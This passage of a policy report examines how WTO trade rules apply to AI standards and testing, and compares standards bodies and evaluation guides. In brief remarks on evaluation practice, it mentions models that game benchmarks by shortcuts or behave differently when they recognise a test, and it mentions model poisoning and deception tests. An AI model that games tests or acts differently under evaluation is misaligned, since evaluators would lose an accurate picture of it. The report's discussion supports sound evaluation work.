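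ISO does not appear to have published the standard after about eighteen months on the fast track. In July 2026, *Authenticity of information*, the project record of the German standards body DIN, still listed nothing later than the January 2025 draft. It also gave the document the number of a committee draft, a stage before the enquiry ballot. The entry may be outdated, or the text may have gone back for more work. The same ISO committee has nevertheless been drafting an extension for PDF files that relies on the unpublished standard. Comments on that draft closed in August 2025, according to *ISO/CD 32008*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS.

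In January 2025, ISO and the IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, a framework for recording the origin and authenticity of media from the committee behind the JPEG image format (ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025)). Its subject overlaps with Content Credentials, so the two committees will have to keep their texts compatible to avoid another pair of competing formats.

China has had a compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content since September 2025, with its own format for the information hidden in files. If ISO published the C2PA text, other governments could ask China in the TBT Committee why it had not used the international format, much as they did over WAPI. A company exporting cameras or editing software could then hope to build the same system into its products for every market. An online service that only generates images would have a weaker basis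 for complaint, because the TBT Agreement covers goods.

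## Whether the rules cover AI models

The TBT Agreement covers goods, and WTO members have never agreed whether software on its own counts as a good. The developer of the program that looks for tumours in hospital scans could build it into a scanner, sell it as a download that the hospital installs, or keep it on servers abroad and let doctors send in scans over the internet. The TBT Agreement covers the scanner, may cover the download and probably does not cover the online service, even if the program finds the same tumours in each case. Online services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which requires much less of governments on standards.

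### The scanner, the download and the online service

A rule on the software inside a scanner or a self-braking car is also a rule on the product, because the software helps determine what the product does. In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, Ko (2026), a Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, finds good reason to apply the TBT Agreement to AI inside physical goods, and cites the Japanese scholar Takemasa Sekine for the same view. Lim (2021), in *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, points out that WTO members have notified rules on drones, self-driving vehicles and connected devices, and infers that they consider such rules to be within the Agreement. These notifications are only modest evidence that the Agreement applies, because a government risks little by notifying a rule that may turn out to fall outside it.

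One product can come under both agreements. In a 1997 dispute over Canada's treatment of foreign magazines, the WTO Appellate Body held that the goods rules and GATS can both apply to a single measure. If the scanner's maker also sold a subscription to a remote model that rechecked every scan, the TBT Agreement would cover the scanner and GATS would cover the subscription. Ko worries that a government might then notify only the hardware part of its rule, so that other members could not judge the rule's full effect on trade.

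Downloads are the least settled case. A program on a disc crosses the border as a good, but WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether the same program is a good or a service when it is sent electronically. The European Union has maintained that electronic deliveries are services, while the United States has leaned towards the goods rules. Those rules apply to every product, whereas the main market-access duties under GATS, the services agreement, apply only in sectors that a government has agreed to open. According to *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by WTO staff, the question is still open and members have not discussed it specifically for AI. The question affects open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A company could run such a model on its own computers or pay a cloud provider to run it, and different trade rules might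 apply to each.

The online service is the clearest candidate for GATS. The WTO report describes the development and implementation of AI as a computer service at its core, and says that GATS applies whatever technology a supplier uses. Old commitments can also cover new technology. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled that China's commitment to open "sound recording distribution services" included selling music online, because the words were general enough for their meaning to change over time. By the same reasoning, a 1990s commitment to open "data processing" could cover a chatbot.

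The service an AI model supplies is harder to classify. A model that drafts contracts could count as a computer service or a legal service, and governments have opened legal services to foreign suppliers much less than computer services. Soprana's doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the classification of AI-powered services as one of the main problems AI poses for trade law.

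### Rules about developers

Even when the AI is inside a physical good, the TBT Agreement covers a rule only if it concerns the product's characteristics or related processes and production methods. Many AI rules instead govern how a company works. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the EU AI Act still qualifies as a technical regulation because it applies to identifiable products, sets characteristics according to their risk and is mandatory. Ko agrees, citing the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and technical documentation.

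The case law is less clear. In a 2014 dispute over an EU ban on seal products, the WTO Appellate Body said that a process must have a sufficient connection to a product's characteristics to count as related to them. In a later case that Malaysia brought over palm oil, a panel took a broad view of characteristics. It treated EU rules on which biofuels qualify as renewable as a technical regulation, although whether a fuel qualifies depends largely on where and how farmers grew the crop.

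A rule that a hiring tool's training data must represent the people who will apply for jobs is closely connected to the product, because the data shape the tool's decisions. A rule that the developer must name a responsible manager is much less connected to it. A panel could therefore find that the TBT Agreement covers some parts of an AI law and not others, even for software inside a machine.

### What the services agreement asks

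GATS deals with standards mainly in Article VI, on domestic regulation. It uses the phrase "technical standards" for requirements that governments impose, whereas in the TBT Agreement a standard is always voluntary.

Article VI:4 instructs the WTO's Council for Trade in Services to develop "any necessary disciplines" so that licensing requirements, qualification requirements and technical standards do not become unnecessary barriers to trade. These disciplines should aim to ensure that requirements are based on objective and transparent criteria and are "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service". This instruction to negotiate places no direct duty on regulators. Members agreed on disciplines for accountancy in 1998 but never brought them into force.

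Under Article VI:5, the interim rule, a complainant must show four things: that the other government had promised to open the sector, that its requirement undermines the promise, that the requirement fails the criteria in Article VI:4, and that nobody could reasonably have expected it when the government made the promise. For AI, the last should be easy to show, because few people in the 1990s expected governments to test chatbots. The first is harder because, by the WTO report's count, only 84 of the 141 national schedules of commitments (the EU has a single schedule) include any computer services, and only 53 cover the whole sector. If online models count as computer services, Article VI:5 doesn't limit the tests that the other 57 governments could impose on them.

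In deciding whether a government has complied, "account shall be taken of international standards" that the government applies and that come from relevant international organisations. Following such a standard therefore counts in a government's favour, but a government that ignores every standard has no duty to explain why. A footnote defines the relevant organisations as international bodies whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, which is close to the TBT Agreement's definition of an international body. ISO and the ITU should qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system the EU drew on, should not, because countries can join only by invitation.

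| | TBT Agreement, Article 2.4 | GATS, Article VI:5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | All technical regulations on goods | Licensing, qualifications and technical standards, only in sectors a government has agreed to open |
| Duty to use international standards | Must use relevant ones as a basis | None; a panel takes account of those the government applies |
| Whose standards | International standardizing bodies, open to all WTO members | "Relevant international organizations", open to all WTO members |
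| Reason needed to depart from a standard | Yes, if it would be effective and appropriate | No |
| Reward for following a standard | Presumption under Article 2.5, for some purposes | Evidence in the government's favour, of unspecified weight |
| Notice of draft rules to the WTO | Yes, if they depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade | No |

The difference would decide how much a foreign developer could object to. Suppose the country with the secret tumour test calculates errors by a formula that contradicts ISO/IEC TS 4213. To apply the formula to a scanner, the country needs a reason why the international document does not suit it. It needs no such reason for the online service, where the complainant would have to prove that the formula is more burdensome than the quality of the service requires. WTO judges have not yet decided a claim of this kind. Under other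 GATS duties, the country still could not single out suppliers from one WTO member for harsher tests, or test only foreign models in sectors it had opened without reservation.

A group of 72 governments, which account for 92.5% of world services trade, has gone somewhat further. Their rules on domestic regulation took effect in February 2024. The governments publish draft rules on licensing, qualifications and technical standards in advance and allow interested people to comment. They promise only to "encourage" their authorities to adopt standards developed through open and transparent processes. The 2024 rules do not require those standards to be international, and they leave out the Article VI:4 criterion that a requirement should be no more burdensome than necessary.

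### Notifications and the Chinese complaint

Governments have so far discussed AI rules mostly in the TBT Committee, despite any doubts about its reach. The EU notified its draft AI Act there in November 2021. The notification covered both stand-alone systems and AI inside products, without separating goods from services. It listed the draft's objectives as preventing deceptive practices, protecting consumers, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonisation. This list stays closer to the purposes named in the TBT Agreement than the description does, which also mentions fundamental rights, a central purpose of the law. In April 2024 Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications, the first AI-specific measure from a developing country.

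The total number of AI notifications depends on the definition. The WTO report counts 71 on related technologies: 19 on connected devices, 18 on autonomous vehicles, 18 on industrial automation and 16 on robotics. By June 2025 members had notified roughly 500 measures on digital products of all kinds and had raised about 50 trade concerns over them. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search. A rule on drones may govern their navigation software without mentioning AI, and a rule on computers may have nothing to do with AI.

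China raised a specific trade concern about the EU draft in March 2022, and the Committee discussed it until June 2023. China objected that the definition of an "AI system" was too broad and asked the EU to narrow it. The EU replied that it had built on the OECD's definition and kept its own technology-neutral so that it would last. China also asked the EU to drop market surveillance authorities' power to demand a system's source code. The EU answered that authorities could use the power only with a reasoned request and only when they needed the code to check a high-risk system.

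China also objected to the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", arguing that this was unrealistic for machine learning and should be deleted or clarified. From November 2022 it also questioned the testing and certification procedures and the size of the fines. The EU said the fines were modelled on existing laws such as its data protection regulation.

The law that the EU adopted in 2024 differs on two of these points. Data must now be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", and authorities can demand source code only after testing and auditing have proved insufficient. European companies and legislators had also pressed for changes, so these cannot be attributed to the Chinese complaint alone. But through the TBT Committee, China obtained public answers while the text could still be amended, which GATS would not have guaranteed.

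Governments can also raise complaints about digital rules in the WTO's Council for Trade in Services. In June 2023, China took an EU proposal on the cybersecurity of "products with digital elements" to the TBT Committee, according to the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023). Three years later it attacked the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act in the services council, alleging that the EU meant to use non-technical criteria to identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" in 18 sectors (Kanth, *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act*, Third World Network, 2026). A government unhappy with a rule on online AI could also complain there, but it would probably see the rule later than it would through the TBT Committee and be unable to cite a duty to use international standards.

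### How well the TBT Agreement fits AI

In the working paper *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, Azevedo (2024), a Brazilian trade lawyer, is hopeful about the WTO because most international texts on AI are voluntary and abstract, while the WTO has binding rules, a dispute system and a committee that already examines draft AI laws. Azevedo also lists obstacles, including uncertainty over whether AI falls within the TBT Agreement and how to choose between different organisations' standards. However, binding rules are less of an advantage if they do not cover online models and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

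Ko is more pessimistic, and argues that the drafters of the TBT Agreement had in mind a product that stays the same after laboratory testing. An AI system may change as its developer updates it or as it learns from new data. Under Article 5.1.2, testing must be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that a product complies. Ko sees a dilemma in the AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If the authorities read the phrase narrowly, an old certificate may not reflect the current system. If they read it broadly, developers could need a new assessment after minor updates, which might be stricter than Article 5.1.2 allows. The Act exempts changes that the developer planned and had assessed in advance, but Ko doubts that developers can predict how a learning system will change.

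Confidentiality is another source of friction. The Act lets a certifier inspect a model's parameters in some cases, while the TBT Agreement requires governments to protect legitimate commercial interests when they handle companies' information. AI companies often rely on secrecy because algorithms are hard to patent. Ko adds that even full access to a model might not explain why it gave a particular answer, so inspecting it might bring little benefit. The Act partly meets this objection by allowing access only after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

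Ko concludes that these problems come more from the design of WTO rules than from the AI Act, and calls for a new approach to technical barriers. That may go too far, because Article 5.2.7 of the TBT Agreement already covers products that change after approval. It limits the new assessment to what is necessary to restore adequate confidence. A regulator could apply this to an updated model by repeating only the tests that the update might affect. The TBT Committee's 2024 guidelines also recommend that testing procedures be "adaptive". The Agreement seems flexible enough for changing products, but its restriction to goods is harder to get around.

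Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, likewise finds WTO rules ill-suited to AI and the AI Act hard to assess under them. WTO staff take no position on reform, but their report includes a survey of ten specialists. One proposed that members notify draft AI measures to the services council, as they do in the TBT Committee. Others wanted a working group or committee on AI, because separate bodies for goods, services and intellectual property each deal with only part of the subject. Some respondents thought AI "discussions-ready" but not yet "treaty-ready". The first proposal would be the easiest to carry out, since it would give other members early warning of rules on online AI, as they had for the EU's draft, without anyone having to decide what counts as a good.

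### Security exceptions

A government that breaks a trade rule can sometimes justify it on national security grounds. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or other supplies for the military, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XIV *bis* of GATS has a nearly identical exception for services.

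The United States maintains that only the government concerned can judge whether the security exception applies. WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit decided that it could examine whether an emergency existed, while leaving the government wide discretion over what was necessary. Russia won because relations between the two countries plainly amounted to an emergency. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members. On the panels' reading, a country that barred a rival's AI model from hospitals would have to point to something more serious than competition for technological leadership. A ban on a model in military supply chains would be easier to defend.

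It is uncertain whether Article XXI can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement, which has no general security exception. Regulators may rarely need one, because the agreement already lists national security as a legitimate purpose for a technical regulation and as a reason to depart from an international testing guide. Article 10.8.3 also lets members withhold information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. A government that tests whether models can help to build weapons could therefore keep its test questions secret.

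Governments can also rely on general exceptions unrelated to war. GATS Article XIV protects measures necessary for public morals, public order, health, privacy or safety, as long as they are not a disguised restriction on trade. These exceptions would be the natural defence for a ban on an AI practice, such as the AI Act's ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour. In the Chinese study *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, Fang uses the Act's prohibited practices to test how far GATS allows such bans. Some specialists in the WTO survey thought exceptions written before the digital age might need revision.

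### AI clauses in digital trade agreements

Some newer digital trade agreements, which are not confined to goods, cover AI. Azevedo found five agreements with specific AI provisions by 2024: four digital economy agreements and one free trade agreement. They include Singapore's agreements with Australia, with the United Kingdom, and with Chile and New Zealand. The wording of the last, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, is typical. Under Article 8.2, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and in doing so "shall endeavour to take into consideration internationally recognised principles or guidelines", including transparency and fairness.

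"Shall endeavour" only requires a government to try, so a complaint would fail against almost any country that had made some effort. The clause also refers to principles and guidelines, a wider category than standards, and does not specify which ones count as internationally recognised. Azevedo considers the agreement between Britain and Singapore the most comprehensive of the five because it also deals with technical standards, transparency in algorithms and opportunities for joint testing. Most of the provisions aim only at cooperation. According to Sekine, the EU does not promote AI governance in its trade or digital economy agreements, despite having the most ambitious AI law.

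Clauses on source code are binding and may restrict AI regulators more than the clauses on AI do. Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement provides that "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code" as a condition for importing, selling or using software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. Regulators may still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, subject to safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian regulator could therefore examine a hiring tool's code after complaints of bias, but requiring every American developer to hand over its code before sale would probably breach the agreement.

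It is less clear whether the ban protects a model's parameters. They are produced by training rather than written by programmers like source code, and the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem. A developer could argue that the parameters are part of those steps, and a regulator could reply that they are data. Tests that only put questions to a model and score its answers avoid this dispute, since they require neither code nor parameters. The wider WTO talks on electronic commerce, which 91 members had joined by June 2024, have not settled the question, because the text that negotiators stabilised in July 2024 left out source code.

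## Who is writing AI evaluation standards

A government that wants to base an AI rule on an international test method has few to choose from. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has published standards on management, risk and the general testing of AI systems, but its method for testing generative AI was still a draft in mid-2026. The most detailed guidance on testing large language models comes from an American agency, a few private groups and a network of government AI institutes. Most of these would probably not count as international bodies under trade rules.

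### SC 42's testing series

SC 42 dates from 2017. According to ISO, it has an American chair until the end of 2027, and ANSI, the US member of ISO, runs its secretariat. Its best-known documents, ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk, contain no test that a laboratory could run on a chatbot.

AI testing has its own series of standards, ISO/IEC 42119. Its overview, published in November (ISO, 2025), explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. Testers start from a system's risks and choose test techniques to match. For a hiring tool at risk of bias against women, they might check the training data as well as the tool's decisions.

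Regulators worried about language models will be more interested in two parts that SC 42 has not finished. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Part 8 covers generative systems that take text and answer in text, and it combines red teaming with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, listed both as under development in January. In April Singapore put Part 8 before SC 42's plenary meeting as the first international standard for testing generative AI, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a government press release from EnterpriseSG. In June ISO still classed Part 8 as a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft.

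SC 42 works slowly. Its members were discussing a proposal on testing AI systems in April 2021 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), but the overview did not appear until four and a half years later, after the release of ChatGPT. It is 34 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs.

More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due at the April plenary, the first in South-East Asia. The hosts also offered training to the region's governments, and ISO ran a workshop for officials from 15 countries. African participation is low. Nigeria and South Africa are the only African countries among the 25 participating members listed for the May 2026 meeting of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

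### China's part in SC 42

Chinese experts sit in all of SC 42's working groups, which write the drafts before national bodies vote. On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator, which oversees the country's standards, told a press conference that China had 155 expert registrations in SC 42 and nearly 400 registered experts across ISO and IEC work on AI. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports both numbers. The 155 are registrations, so someone who sits in two groups is counted twice.

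Having more experts doesn't give China more votes, but it lets China propose projects, supply editors and answer comments while the wording can still change. Büthe and Mattli linked this kind of early involvement to influence. Senior posts are spread more widely. In November 2024, experts from China, Canada, Ireland and Japan each convened one of the five main working groups. Americans convened the fifth, chaired SC 42 and managed its business.

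Press accounts of the November press conference differ on what the number 78 refers to. Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* reports that China has led the development of 78 international standards. *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reports that Beijing plans to adapt 78 Chinese national standards for use abroad.

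The figure of 78 AI standards comes from China's market regulator, which has used it for two different things. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives it as the number of international AI standards whose development China has led. Sun Wei, deputy head of the regulator's standards innovation department, divided these into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing. 每经网's *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026), citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that China had published 15 national AI standards in foreign languages and was having 78 translated into 12 languages. The match between the two figures appears to be a coincidence.

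Only the international figure is relevant to ISO and the IEC, and it overstates China's weight in SC 42 because it counts projects China leads across all ISO and IEC committees, including unfinished ones. One such project, on AI models for running cities, had only been formally approved as a project. Another, on predicting when industrial machines will need repair, has published its first part. Still, in 2024 four government agencies aimed only to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024). Leading a project takes more than joining one, so by its own count China has gone far past that goal.

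One of these texts, ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024), already has some standing in Europe. It describes a process for managing the quality of training data. According to IT之家's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, European bodies have adopted it and more than 30 countries will use it as a technical reference in assessing AI compliance. The Bulgarian account credits the European Union, but the EU has 27 members, so the number fits the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC better. Their adoption of a text does not by itself create a presumption of conformity under EU law. China led the project, but SC 42 developed the standard in a working group with an American convenor, so leading a project does not amount to controlling the committee.

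China and several other countries have also proposed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. China's regulator calls it the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Other national bodies can still amend it or vote it down.

China's national committees write their own tests too. The cybersecurity committee TC260 has set pass marks for chatbots, and Ming Pao's *中國加快推進AI國家標準研製* (2025) reported that China issued national standards on large models early in 2025, including one on evaluation metrics and methods. Translations of these documents, including Khmer and Lao versions, should lower the cost of certifying Chinese models abroad. A regulator in Laos may adopt one, but it could not claim the presumption in Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement, because the document is a foreign national standard. China needs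 the international bodies to secure that presumption, so its 2025 action plan on AI governance favours working through the ITU, ISO and the IEC, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

### ITU and IEEE

The ITU's strongest claim to a role in writing AI standards is its membership, which includes almost every state. Its early work on AI testing was in medicine, where it ran a group with the World Health Organization from 2018 to 2023 on benchmarks for health software. Its study groups also issue recommendations on assessing AI models, though the ITU's main expertise is still in telecommunications.

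IEEE publishes the 7000 series on the ethics of AI and other autonomous systems. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that a tester can check, and IEEE 7003 covers bias in algorithms. IEEE also works with ISO, despite their rivalry over trade rules. It co-owns the software testing standards on which SC 42 based its overview, and in 2022 ISO and the IEC adopted IEEE 7000, which covers ethical concerns in system design.

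In December 2025 the IEC, ISO and the ITU issued a joint statement on AI standards in Seoul. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments: to bring social questions into technical standards, to understand better how standards affect human rights, to include more kinds of participants, and to train people. None of these divides work on AI standards between the three organisations, so the ITU and SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, can still write competing test methods.

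### American guidance and private tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency for measurement science. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and, like ISO/IEC 23894, covers risk management. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, handles most of its AI testing. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

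In early 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. It covers tests in which software gives a model a set of questions and scores the answers. Anyone could comment, but a US agency decides the content, so the document is national guidance even if many people in other countries use it.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has produced a ready-to-run benchmark called AILuminate. It gives a chatbot prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the answers on a five-step scale, largely by comparison with reference systems. Some prompts are kept secret so that developers cannot train on them. As a category A liaison of SC 42, MLCommons could propose its own documents for adoption.

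METR, a research non-profit that specialises in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser), has published an example protocol for testing them. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities, for example in biology and cyberattacks. Neither organisation is an SC 42 liaison, although their staff could join a national delegation.

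### The Network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and published a short list of agreed principles in February 2026. They published their first full guide in July at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

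*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers automated testing of language models with existing benchmarks, mostly for capability. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft, and refers readers to it for more detail at almost every step. The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimisation", and gives it more attention.

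Suppose a tax authority hires a laboratory to help it choose between two models for answering the public's questions. The laboratory would work through the guide roughly as follows.

1. *Objective.* It writes down why it is testing before it starts. Comparing two models for a help desk calls for a different test from finding out whether criminals could misuse one of them.
2. *Construct.* It defines the exact ability it wants to measure, such as answering ordinary taxpayers' questions correctly under current law. It states what it has excluded, perhaps corporate tax, and measures separate skills separately, so that poor arithmetic does not look like ignorance of the rules.
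3. *Benchmark.* It surveys existing benchmarks and checks what each really measures. If both models score 98%, the benchmark is "saturated" and cannot separate them. If the questions are on the internet, the models may have seen them in training. Scores from trained tax staff would show whether 70% is good or bad.
4. *Protocol.* It fixes its procedures. The scoring must be the same for both models, but the prompts need not be. If the authority wants to know the best that each model can do, one that suits only one of them would mislead it. If an AI model grades the answers, the laboratory compares a sample of its grades with human ones.
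5. *Elicitation.* It adjusts the prompts and settings until each model shows what it can do, and records every change. It notes whether the developer's safeguards were on, because a refusal can look like a lack of ability.
6. *Running and debugging.* It starts with small runs, keeps complete logs and reads transcripts. It looks for models that found the answers by a shortcut, that behaved differently because they recognised a test, or that performed badly because the hosting company served a degraded version.

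If a laboratory improves its prompts during elicitation on the same questions it uses for the final score, the prompts will partly fit those questions and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

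With a benchmark of 500 questions, that could mean 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the result. If a model then answers 80% of the 125 correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 125), about 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way. From those scores alone, the tax authority could not be confident that a rival scoring 85% was better. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs. But for small benchmarks the suggested split makes the final measurement imprecise, and a formal standard would have to set a minimum precision.

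### What the guide leaves out

The Network's guide leaves out most of the tests that bear directly on serious harm. It does not cover red teaming, tests of agents, or tests of a model's tendencies, such as how likely it is to deceive a user. It also excludes assessments that need specialist knowledge, studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do with a search engine, and tests in open-ended real situations. For some of these, it refers readers to other sources, such as METR's protocol for agents. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

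A regulator worried about biological weapons would therefore learn from the guide how to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but much less about whether the model helps an amateur, whether its safeguards hold, or what score should cause alarm. These omissions are reasonable in a first document, since automated question sets are probably the easiest tests to agree on and the first that new testing firms will run. But no one could base a full safety rule on the guide. The British institute says the next guides will give particular attention to agents.

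The February principles in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* included testing in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. None of the July steps covers this, so a laboratory could follow all of them and test a model only in English.

### How the contenders compare

The table applies the main questions of the recognition checklist to each contender.

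| Body | Members | Open to every WTO member? | Consensus | Relevance to AI testing | Overlap | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | Yes | Yes, then national votes | Broad; generative AI tests in draft | Liaises with ITU, IEEE and MLCommons | Seats and some training; few African members |
| ITU | 194 states, plus companies and universities | Yes | Normally | Strongest in telecoms and health | With SC 42 on AI generally | Almost all have a seat |
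| IEEE | Individuals and organisations | Yes, by direct membership | 75% approval in ballots | Transparency, bias, software testing | Shares some standards with ISO and IEC | May join; no national seats |
| NIST and CAISI | None; a US agency | No; foreigners may comment | The agency decides | High for language models | The Network built on its draft | Comments only |
| China's national committees | Chinese bodies and firms | No | National procedures | High, but some tests reflect Chinese political rules | Feeds projects into ISO and IEC | Translations, no seats |
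| MLCommons | Companies, universities, individuals | Probably, by direct membership | Among participants | High; a working benchmark | Liaison of SC 42 | May join; no national seats |
| METR | None; a research organisation | No | Its staff decide | High for agents | The Network refers to its protocol | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI companies | No | Among member companies | High for dangerous capabilities | With the Network and NIST | None |
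| The Network | Ten government members | Apparently not | Among the ten | High for automated tests, otherwise narrow | Builds on NIST; shares a source with SC 42's Part 8 | Kenya |

SC 42 and the ITU could easily persuade a WTO panel that they are international bodies. IEEE has a fair case, though not under EU law. MLCommons could argue that direct membership makes it open too, but it would also have to show that governments recognise its work as standardisation and that a benchmark counts as a standard. The other five are not open enough to qualify, and NIST and the Chinese committees are also national bodies. The bodies with the strongest legal claims have so far finished the least work on testing language models, partly because consulting dozens of countries takes time. The Network, by contrast, took only about seven months to get from its San Diego meeting to its guide.

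### Why the Network probably fails, and how its text could still succeed

Countries could join the treaty group in the tuna case only by invitation, and the Network looks similar. Its ten members are its ten founders, and nothing suggests that other governments can join by right. India, China and Brazil are not members, although the Network planned a meeting at India's AI summit in February 2026. Companies and civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, which helps with transparency but does not give any WTO member a say in the text.

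Opening the Network to outsiders now would not make the July guide an international standard, because a body must be open at every stage of a standard's development. The guide is advice, and nobody has presented it as a WTO standard, so it creates no duties for outsiders. But a Network member that builds a testing rule on it also gets no credit for following an international standard.

The guide could still reach SC 42. If the Network agreed, a national body that participates in SC 42, such as Britain's BSI, could propose it for adoption, as could the European Commission, which is a category A liaison. The Network could also apply to become a recognised submitter, although it might struggle to meet the criteria as a loose grouping of government institutes. By any of these routes, opponents could still object that the guide was drafted in a closed process.

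Carrying the ideas into SC 42's ordinary drafting, where every national body can take part from the beginning, would be safer. Singapore is already doing something close to this. Its draft for Part 8 of the 42119 series builds on a government "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models, which the Network's guide also cites on trial runs and the choice of graders. Part 8 would also fill a gap by including red teaming.

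American texts have a similar route into international standards. Since 2025, NIST has run a pilot project in which it writes preliminary "zero drafts", including one on AI testing, and gives them to standards bodies to develop. If SC 42 took up ideas from AI 800-2 in this way, other countries could change them, which they cannot do with NIST's own document.

### Safety institutes and formal standards

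In 2024 the policy researcher Kristina Fort argued that AI safety institutes were well placed to contribute to international standards because they had technical staff, had a mandate to work internationally and could bring companies and academics together. They were also part of government, unlike the firms that dominate many standards committees. Fort proposed three overlapping tracks: one for the governments that had signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul that year, one that included both the United States and China, and one open to the whole world.

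The like-minded track has advanced furthest, through the Network, but the Network's purpose has changed. The American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the Network later did the same. It now describes its work as measurement science that supports the "trusted adoption" of AI. This narrower technical aim may make agreement easier, but it also helps explain why a network founded by safety institutes began with tests of capability.

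Worldwide standards work takes place in SC 42, where Singapore has followed Fort's recommendation more clearly than anyone else. In its July post, the British institute also described coordination with standards bodies as part of the Network's job. But the Network is not on SC 42's list of liaison organisations, so its influence there depends on what individual members choose to bring to the committee.

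Fort's American–Chinese track does not exist as a separate forum. NIST says American participation in the Network aims for technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which makes an invitation to China unlikely. The two countries' engineers meet instead in SC 42, which has an American chair and Chinese experts in every working group. The chair's term ends in December 2027, about when ISO's usual 36-month limit would require decisions on the generative AI tests now in draft.

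## The EU AI Act as a test case

The European Union ordered new standards for the central duties of its AI Act instead of using those SC 42 had already published. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, and judged it unsuitable. In October 2026, the Commission gave legal force to a European standard on nearly the same subject. Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government needs a good reason not to use a relevant international standard. The Commission's reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 is built around the company's goals, whereas the Act protects the people affected by the company's software. That is mostly right, though the Commission overstates the difference.

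### From request to presumption

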